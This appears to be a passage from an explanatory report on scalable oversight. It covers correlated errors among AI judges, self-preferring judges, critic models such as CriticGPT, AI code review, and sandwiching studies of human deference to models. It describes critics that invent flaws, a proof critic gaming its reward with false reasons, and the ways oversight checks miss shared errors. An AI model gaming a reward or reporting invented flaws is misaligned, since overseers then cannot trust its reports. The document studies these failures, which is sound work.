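The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent over 14 open models. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrects 60 per cent of the mistakes in a user's message would correct only about 21 per cent of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot. Reasoning models, whose training includes long solutions with false starts and corrections, had almost no blind spot.

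The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore out of date. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that open models, including those without special training in long reasoning, often recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and they also get better at checking other models' solutions.

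Inserted mistakes are a gentle test, though, because the model might never have made them itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they were someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Some of the rest may have been beyond their knowledge. Either way, changing the apparent author did not expose them, so a fresh copy of the model in the role of reviewer would probably miss most of them too. (*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a 2026 paper on chains of automatic checks, cites the 64.5 per cent as the share of models' own errors that survive self-checking. Tsui's figure is about inserted errors.)

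Outside information can expose some errors that reflection does not. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions for which all eight candidate answers agreed. Between 13 and 22 per cent of these answers were wrong, depending on the question set. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieving documents with arguments against the answer overturned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones.

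Those rates sound better than they are, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Suppose 180 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the documents overturn 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 4 per cent of the right ones. They then overturn 36 wrong answers and about 33 right ones. Nearly half of the changes replace a right answer, so a changed answer is worth checking again before accepting it.

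Outside information can also be false. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes mathematical agents whose tools occasionally returned a corrupted result. On a small set of 31 problems, accuracy fell most when the agents did no checking, and requiring them to review the result recovered much of the loss. Reflection helped here because the mistake came from outside the model.

### When two checkers miss the same flaw

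Adding another checker is the obvious remedy for a checker that misses flaws. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share m of all flaws, and let φ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is:

m² + φ·m(1 − m)

The term m² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from shared error. If each checker misses 20 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of flaws get past both. If φ is 0.6, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6 per cent, more than three times as high.

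Each checker would miss only 20 per cent of all flaws, but 68 per cent of those the other had missed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* describes this as a survivorship effect. The errors that pass the early checks are mostly the kind that later checks also miss, so each extra check removes fewer errors than you would expect from its overall detection rate.

Making both checkers more accurate doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each misses 1 per cent of flaws. They would both miss one flaw in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about 60 in 10,000 if their misses were correlated with φ at 0.6.

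### How alike models' mistakes are

Two large studies from 2025 found that different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies.

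Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A model got credit for making the same mistake as the judge, and none for being right where the judge was wrong. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. This is a problem for oversight, because the system under evaluation may be stronger than the judge.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for this expected agreement and found that the mistakes of 130 models became more alike as the models became more capable, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions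 accounted for little of the trend.

More recent models fit the pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, and the average correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.56. With an error rate of 8 per cent, the formula implies that two of these judges err together about 7.4 times as often as independent judges would, and the researchers measured 7.7 times. They could not identify the cause, though adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among leading models on these pairs. Because φ covers every kind of wrong verdict, it is only a guide to how often two checkers miss the same flaw.

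In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 advanced science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was the same quantity per gram. In another, they identified the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. Voting can't correct such errors, because they come from habits of presentation or modelling that all the models share.

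The same limit applies to larger panels. If n judges have an average error correlation φ, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a φ of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. However, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

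Voting still helps in some settings. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a vote among eleven models agreed with people on 96.0 per cent of conversations, against 92.5 per cent for the best single judge. Those judges were unanimous on only 28 per cent of the conversations, so the vote had many individual quirks to cancel. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that asking more AI judges can make wrong answers more likely to be accepted when the judges share blind spots. It also reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so a checker's measured miss rate may understate how often it will miss errors from the next model.

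### Judges that favour their own answers

When a model compares its own answer with someone else's, shared error takes the form of a preference for its own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that leading models recognise and favour their own outputs, and that the models better at recognising them are more biased.

A model may also prefer its own answer because it is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two cases. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, r the share of those in which it prefers its own answer, and u the share of the remaining comparisons in which it prefers its own answer anyway. Then:

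bias = (1 − w)·u − w·(1 − r)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons. The judge chooses its own answer in 60 of those 70, and in 10 of the other 30. It has chosen its own answer 70 times, which is how often that answer was better, so its bias is zero. Yet it wrongly chose its own answer in a third of the comparisons it should have lost. For oversight, this rate, u, is the one to monitor, just as q0 is in assisted evaluation.

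Stronger models tend to have a higher u. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that when the judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, the more accurate models favoured their own answer more often. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the effect.

Judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, so excluding a model from judging itself is not enough to remove this bias. In one of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 41 per cent for the small Qwen model. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves,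 even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Looking for an independent checker

People often suggest a different model, or a human, as a more independent checker. The evidence for using a different model is modest. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. One review by the Claude model in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song also could not verify some of the same-model records.

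Models of very different capability make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Two checkers with error rates m₁ and m₂ and error correlation φ are both wrong at the rate m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). The leading models were wrong on about 8 per cent of the pairs and the open ones on about 34 per cent, so a leading model and an open one would both be wrong on roughly 3.6 per cent, against 4.8 per cent for two leading models. Adding a weak checker would therefore expose slightly more errors than adding a second leading model, but the two checkers would disagree on about 35 of every 100 items instead of six, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

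People's errors correlate with models' errors, though less strongly than models' errors correlate with each other (a φ of 0.41 against 0.60 in Shi and colleagues' comparison). *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports a positive correlation in forecasting, and that prompting a model to think differently from people does not reliably change it. Both people and models have trouble spotting omissions. If the hospital plan never mentions a backup, for example, there is no faulty sentence to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models noticed 30 to 68 per cent of missing steps in an argument, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions, and people also found omissions the hardest flaw to spot.

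People also lose some of their independence once they see an assistant's answers. Calculated from the accuracy figures that Shi and colleagues report, the correlation between human errors and Sonnet's was 0.39 for unaided raters and 0.62 for raters who saw Sonnet's three suggestions. The correlation with Gemini's errors was 0.41 without help and 0.68 with subtasks. After either kind of help, human errors overlapped with the assistant's at least as much as the two models' errors overlapped with each other. Collecting the human verdict separately avoids this, but people then miss flaws that a critique could have shown them.

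## Trained critic models: flaws found, missed and invented

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate human critiques. OpenAI's CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques instead, so it could become better at critiquing than the people who trained it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it from a model in the GPT-4 family and described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes the passages it objects to and comments on each one. Almost all the answers came from ChatGPT's training data, and the researchers kept those that were at least half Python code.

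### Planting bugs to train a critic

Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained an invented problem or a nitpick, and how good it was overall. The researchers used the overall ratings to train a reward model, then used that model to train the critic, following the method OpenAI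 had used for InstructGPT.

A contractor who has planted a bug in code knows about at least one real flaw and can easily see which critiques mention it. Contractors rating critiques of unmodified code would often have had to guess, because they would have needed to work out whether an obscure complaint was true and whether every critique had missed something worse, and many answers contain no serious bug at all. Contractors agreed most about whether a critique included the known bug, and their overall preferences were also more consistent on code with planted bugs. Critics trained without such code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 did the grading in that comparison.

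A contractor who knows about the planted bug still has to decide whether a critique's other complaints are genuine. The bugs that people think of planting also differ from the ones that models produce. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs held back for testing than contractors paid to review the code. So did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

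To test CriticGPT on natural errors, the researchers used ChatGPT answers in which a contractor had already found a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63 per cent of comparisons. This figure measures preference, not how many bugs each critique caught. The test also can't show how well CriticGPT finds the natural errors that people overlook, because a person had already caught every bug in the set.

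In another experiment, researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6 per cent got a similarly poor rating.

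The 24 per cent counts only answers that the critic had flagged, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. If the critic flagged half of all answers, its critiques lowered the ratings of 12 per cent of the whole set. If it flagged a quarter, they lowered the ratings of 6 per cent, no more than when contractors took a second look without help. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes, since the contractors read the critique before they judged the answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after seeing an invented problem.

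The critics did find bugs that classifiers missed. The researchers trained these classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time. By contrast, Saunders and colleagues had found that their model's critiques of summaries left out some of the flaws it could detect.

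### Catching more and inventing more

In one published example, CriticGPT made a valid criticism and a dubious one of the same code. ChatGPT had been asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called /safedir_old would also pass. CriticGPT found this security hole. It also objected that the function could only read files and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities" as a result, which overstated a minor point. A reviewer who confirms the first criticism may then accept the second too readily.

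McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious. Its claims were more often correct, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search procedure. It forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, generates four possible continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. From the 28 critiques this produces, it chooses the one with the highest value of:

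reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

A higher λ favours longer critiques, but the reward model gives a lower score to a critique padded with weak complaints. McAleese and colleagues used four settings of λ, which gave critiques with about two, three, four and five quoted passages on average. They normally used the setting that gave four. The search lets developers choose how many false alarms to risk to catch more bugs. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

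Contractors also edited critiques that CriticGPT had drafted. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, probably because contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but less often added new ones. Deleting comments can remove false alarms, but it can't uncover a bug that CriticGPT missed. The edited critiques also had more invented problems than the ones contractors wrote alone, so contractors failed to catch some of CriticGPT's false claims.

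### A hundred outputs

Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject 100 outputs, 10 of which are flawed. Without help, they find three of the flaws and wrongly reject one sound output. A thorough critic reports the real flaw in nine of the flawed outputs, but also invents a serious flaw in 18 of the 90 sound ones. A cautious critic reports six of the real flaws and invents six. With either critic, the reviewer believes two thirds of the real reports and one third of the invented ones, and finds none of the flaws the critic missed.

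| Help | Flawed outputs rejected | False acceptances | Sound outputs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Cautious critic | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Thorough critic | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The thorough critic leaves the fewest false acceptances but causes the most errors overall. Whether it's the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false acceptance does harm A and a wrongly rejected output does harm R, the thorough critic is better than the cautious one when 4A + 6R is less than 6A + 2R, that is, when A is more than twice R. A false acceptance is probably that harmful if the output is a plan that could destroy a hospital's records, but probably not if it's a slightly clumsy paragraph.

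Invented reports also make up a larger share of the critic's output as the system under review improves. If only two of the 100 outputs are flawed, the thorough critic makes about 1.8 real reports and 19.6 invented ones, and the reviewer wrongly rejects more than five sound outputs for each flawed one. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on filtering false reports of security flaws, describes a similar problem at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to the paper, the project permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent.

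CriticGPT's two main test sets contained only answers with a known bug, so they can't show how often it would mark correct code as wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that other language models often do this, and that more elaborate prompts can make them worse.

### Whether the labels or the model improved

The researchers directly tested whether critiques lead to more accurate verdicts. They collected pairs of solutions to hard competitive programming problems, with one solution in each pair that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them.

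This early critic did not use the search procedure, and the researchers suspect the test was unfair to it. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions whose correctness was hard to judge, but showed the contractors only one critique of each. Still, the result is a reason not to treat longer lists of bugs as proof of better judgement.

McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether critic-assisted labels produce a better model. This would have required training one model on labels collected with the critic's help and another on labels collected without it, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own into the labels.

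### Rewarding a critic for finding real flaws

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this happened when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors, or 0 for fatal ones. The critic wrote an analysis and gave its own score, and its reward depended on how close the two scores were:

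reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

A critic could therefore report that a flawed proof failed at a step that was sound, give it a score of 0, and earn the full reward. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker on experts' ratings of the critic's analyses. This checker rated whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and the critic's reward was multiplied by that rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second checker also supplied these quality ratings, so the critic may partly have learned to produce analyses that this checker rated highly. But rewarding critics for reporting real flaws makes sense for assisted evaluation, because a person can only check the reasons a critic gives.

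DeepSeek then used the critic to train a model that writes proofs. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels for new proofs. The system analysed each proof several times and checked every reported flaw. If no reported flaw held up, it labelled the proof correct, so if every analysis had missed a flaw, the training data would have included a flawed proof labelled correct. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. Experts assessed the final model's proofs on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and it scored 118 out of 120. This shows that a critic can help train a very strong model, but the researchers had no comparison to show how much the critic contributed by helping human labellers.

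*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a newer proof critic, also rewarded for finding the flaws that experts had identified. It checks each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight checks accept it. This catches flaws that most of the checks miss, but it also makes the critic more likely to reject sound proofs. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of rejecting a sound proof, the eight together would reject about 34 per cent of sound proofs.

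Repeated checks can also fail to expose an invented flaw. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security hole, even though some of them had been assigned to find fault with the claim. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist.

### Code review as assisted evaluation

Software companies now use AI critics every day. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a code change, called a pull request, an AI reviewer comments on it, and a person usually decides what to do. OpenAI's reviewer is based on the same model as Codex, the company's coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

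Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They weigh each comment by its expected value. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage done by a false alarm:

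value = p·S − V − (1 − p)·F

The comment is worth making if p, its chance of being right, is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour (S), checking the comment takes ten minutes (V), and a false alarm wastes another five (F). The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 23 per cent chance of being right. If checking took three minutes, the threshold would fall to about 12 per cent. A good explanation can shorten checking by that much. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that explanations from language models cut the average time people needed to check an automated bug warning from about ten minutes to about three.

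More information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. When OpenAI let the reviewer read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) describes tests in which the reviewer caught 98 per cent of the required rule violations when it had the project's own written rules, compared with 58.3 per cent without them. However, broad rules tended to produce needless comments.

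OpenAI uses a different balance when it trains models to write code. It accepts more false alarms from the automatic checks so that they catch as many mistakes as possible. Nobody has to read those false alarms, but they still affect the model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy such a checker may become overly cautious.

### What developers do with the comments

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own. Authors changed the code after 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work. But when they reduced how much the reviewer could reason, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. This could be because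 the reviewer shares blind spots with the model that wrote the code, though model-written bugs may simply be harder to find.

At Anthropic, a team of AI agents reviews nearly every pull request and checks its own findings before posting them. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. The actual rate of incorrect findings could be higher, because an engineer may ignore an incorrect one without marking it.

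Missed flaws are harder to count, but past failures offer some evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a retrospective analysis found that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Those bugs had already escaped the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to catch than average, and catching a third of them would be valuable.

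Studies of public projects give very different figures for how often developers act on AI review comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 per cent of those that people suggested. But in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), developers marked as resolved 72.9 per cent of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2 per cent of those from the coding tool Cursor and 54.8 per cent of those from Codex.

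The researchers counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Zhong and colleagues required the final code to resemble the suggested code. Cynthia and colleagues counted any comment thread marked as resolved, which a developer can do without changing the code.

Neither figure translates directly into a false-alarm rate. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply and found that 28.7 per cent were incorrect. For another 24 per cent, the developer had made a different fix, so the AI may have been right about the problem. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 67 of them, but in 114 the developer had accepted the suggestion and left the thread open. Developers had replied to only about 7 per cent of unresolved comments, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are mostly unknown.

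A high rate of action on comments can be a bad sign, because developers who believed every comment would also act on the invented flaws, and the reviewer would look perfect. These figures also leave out the flaws the reviewer misses, which produce no comment to act on. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

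## Sandwiching experiments and deference to the assistant

Counting the flaws that a person and an AI reviewer both miss requires someone who knows the right answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, which she called sandwiching.

### How sandwiching works

Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model was trained on more text about illnesses and remedies than most people ever read, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. It could potentially give better advice than ordinary people, but not as good as doctors. In a sandwiching experiment, people without medical training try to get good advice from the model, perhaps by questioning it, retraining it or using other AI tools. Doctors then check the result.

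In sandwiching experiments, non-experts stand in for future overseers, who may have to supervise systems that know more than anyone. Nobody could then say for certain whether the supervision had worked, but today experts can still catch the non-experts' mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the work as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well, and experts then review it. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method and repeat the exercise. They hope to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt.

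Experts have to stay out of the inner loop, and Cotra agreed in reply to a comment on the post that data from experts should not be used in training. A model trained on doctors' answers might give excellent advice, but that wouldn't show that laypeople can supervise it.

One commenter doubted that the problem has a good solution, because people have faced it for centuries. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants from a contract. The commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might need new ideas, and hoped that attempting it would produce them.

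Cotra also conceded that the proposed projects do not specifically target a model that behaves well under supervision and causes harm later. Experts can no longer check the results once models surpass all of them at a task. Cotra starts by assuming that a method that has worked on several sandwiched tasks has a good chance of continuing to work, but whether it does must depend on why it worked.

### An encouraging first test

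Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Ten people took part, five on each of two tasks, and each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Most educated adults could answer those questions after reading the story, so the researchers allowed only five minutes. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested this approach of turning capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model.

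| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert performance, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored much higher than the model did alone and than they did without it. They described sensible ways of checking its answers. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and looked it up. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

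The experiment was easier than real oversight because the researchers revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Future overseers won't get this feedback. The researchers also excluded the best performer on each task. Without help, one had scored 84 per cent on the exam questions and the other 89 per cent on the stories. Those two didn't fit the role of non-expert, but excluding them makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help.

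People also became more confident, sometimes too confident. On 84 of the exam questions, the vote of the four assisted participants reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but it was wrong on about 16 of them.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the transcripts from this experiment and looked for signs that the questioning had worked. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

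Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If someone knows a share k of the answers and copies a model that is right on a share a of the remainder, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)·a

With four options, people who know about 43 per cent of the answers and guess the rest would be expected to score 57.2 per cent, which was the unaided score. If they had copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right 57.2 per cent of the time on those questions too, they would have scored 75.6 per cent, close to the 75.4 per cent they actually scored with its help. The closeness is partly luck, since people don't always recognise what they know. But copying the model when unsure could account for the whole result without anyone evaluating its arguments.

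The correction rate would also look respectable, because people who followed this strategy would already know the right answer to about 43 per cent of the questions the model got wrong. That share falls as models learn more of what people know. Even if it stayed the same, the team's advantage over the model, k(1 − a), would shrink from 18 points to about 2 once the model was right 95 per cent of the time.

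The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way. Hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The story questions also look different, since the number of messages had no relation to accuracy and people scored 76.8 per cent where the formula predicts 72. Few participants could have known the answers in advance, so looking up the model's quotations may have helped them answer correctly.

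### Talking to a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran Study 1, in which prior knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They were given tactics from Bowman and colleagues' participants as guidance. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

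Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation, barely better than guessing, and 71 per cent of the time afterwards. That is a large improvement, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's direct answers. Offering some of them a £6 bonus for an effective questioning strategy made no detectable difference.

Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73 per cent and the others 69, but the researchers' planned test did not show that the arguments improved accuracy overall. The arguments did make people less ready to follow the model. Talking with the model multiplied the odds participants gave its direct answer by about three if they had read both arguments and by about five if they had not.

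In the study's most hopeful result, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, with no comparable loss of accuracy when it was right. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a correction rate of 37.5 per cent. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 12, participants had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere or apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. In the other 40, participants exposed a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining the model's responses to different questions. Skilful questioning therefore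 corrected roughly a fifth of the model's 192 mistakes.

Even that fifth may not last. Looking for contradictions works on a model that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question, but it would be much less useful with a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

### Research that strengthened a wrong answer

Participants in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. For Study 2, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first impression, then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They also did about 20 minutes of online research per question, but could not use chatbots. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12.

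Half of them also received six research guidelines that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question was which of two Lojban sentences, differing by a single word, better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's argument was that one word meant crying and the other screaming. The most urgent guidelines were to look up both words, which seems like good advice. Less urgent ones included checking for idioms that might affect the translation.

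The guidelines did not help. People who had them scored 73 per cent and people without them 74. Given the spread of scores, any true gain is unlikely to be much more than one point. Neither group beat the 75 per cent it would have scored by copying GPT-4.

People who received the guidelines moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than people who didn't, but just as far towards it when it was wrong.

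A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others got only 24 and 28. GPT-4's answers seem to have pulled the scores of both weak and strong participants towards its own. This is only a guess, because the group had just ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random. The group's true average could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-sixties to the low eighties.

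The researchers hoped to teach a newer model, GPT-4o, to do what the two best performers had done. They trained it on 72 records of those people's searches, but its answers were no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

The most troubling result was that participants believed GPT-4's answers more strongly after their research than before it, including the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues relate this to automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for an answer one already has, whether or not it came from a machine.

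Relying on GPT-4 was reasonable in itself. If a model is right three times in four, someone who knows no Lojban should give its answer a probability of 75 per cent. In Study 1, people gave the model's direct answer an average probability of about 53 per cent before talking to it and 81 per cent afterwards, only slightly more than its record justified. Automation bias begins when this reasonable trust stops people from looking properly for mistakes. One freelancer in Study 2 who admitted to not understanding a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

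The rise in confidence after research is harder to defend. Research should make people less sure of a wrong answer on average, provided the sources are sound and people read them fairly. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes participants' explanations. One was sure the AI was right because nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another followed the guidelines, found the results agreed with the AI, and took this as support.

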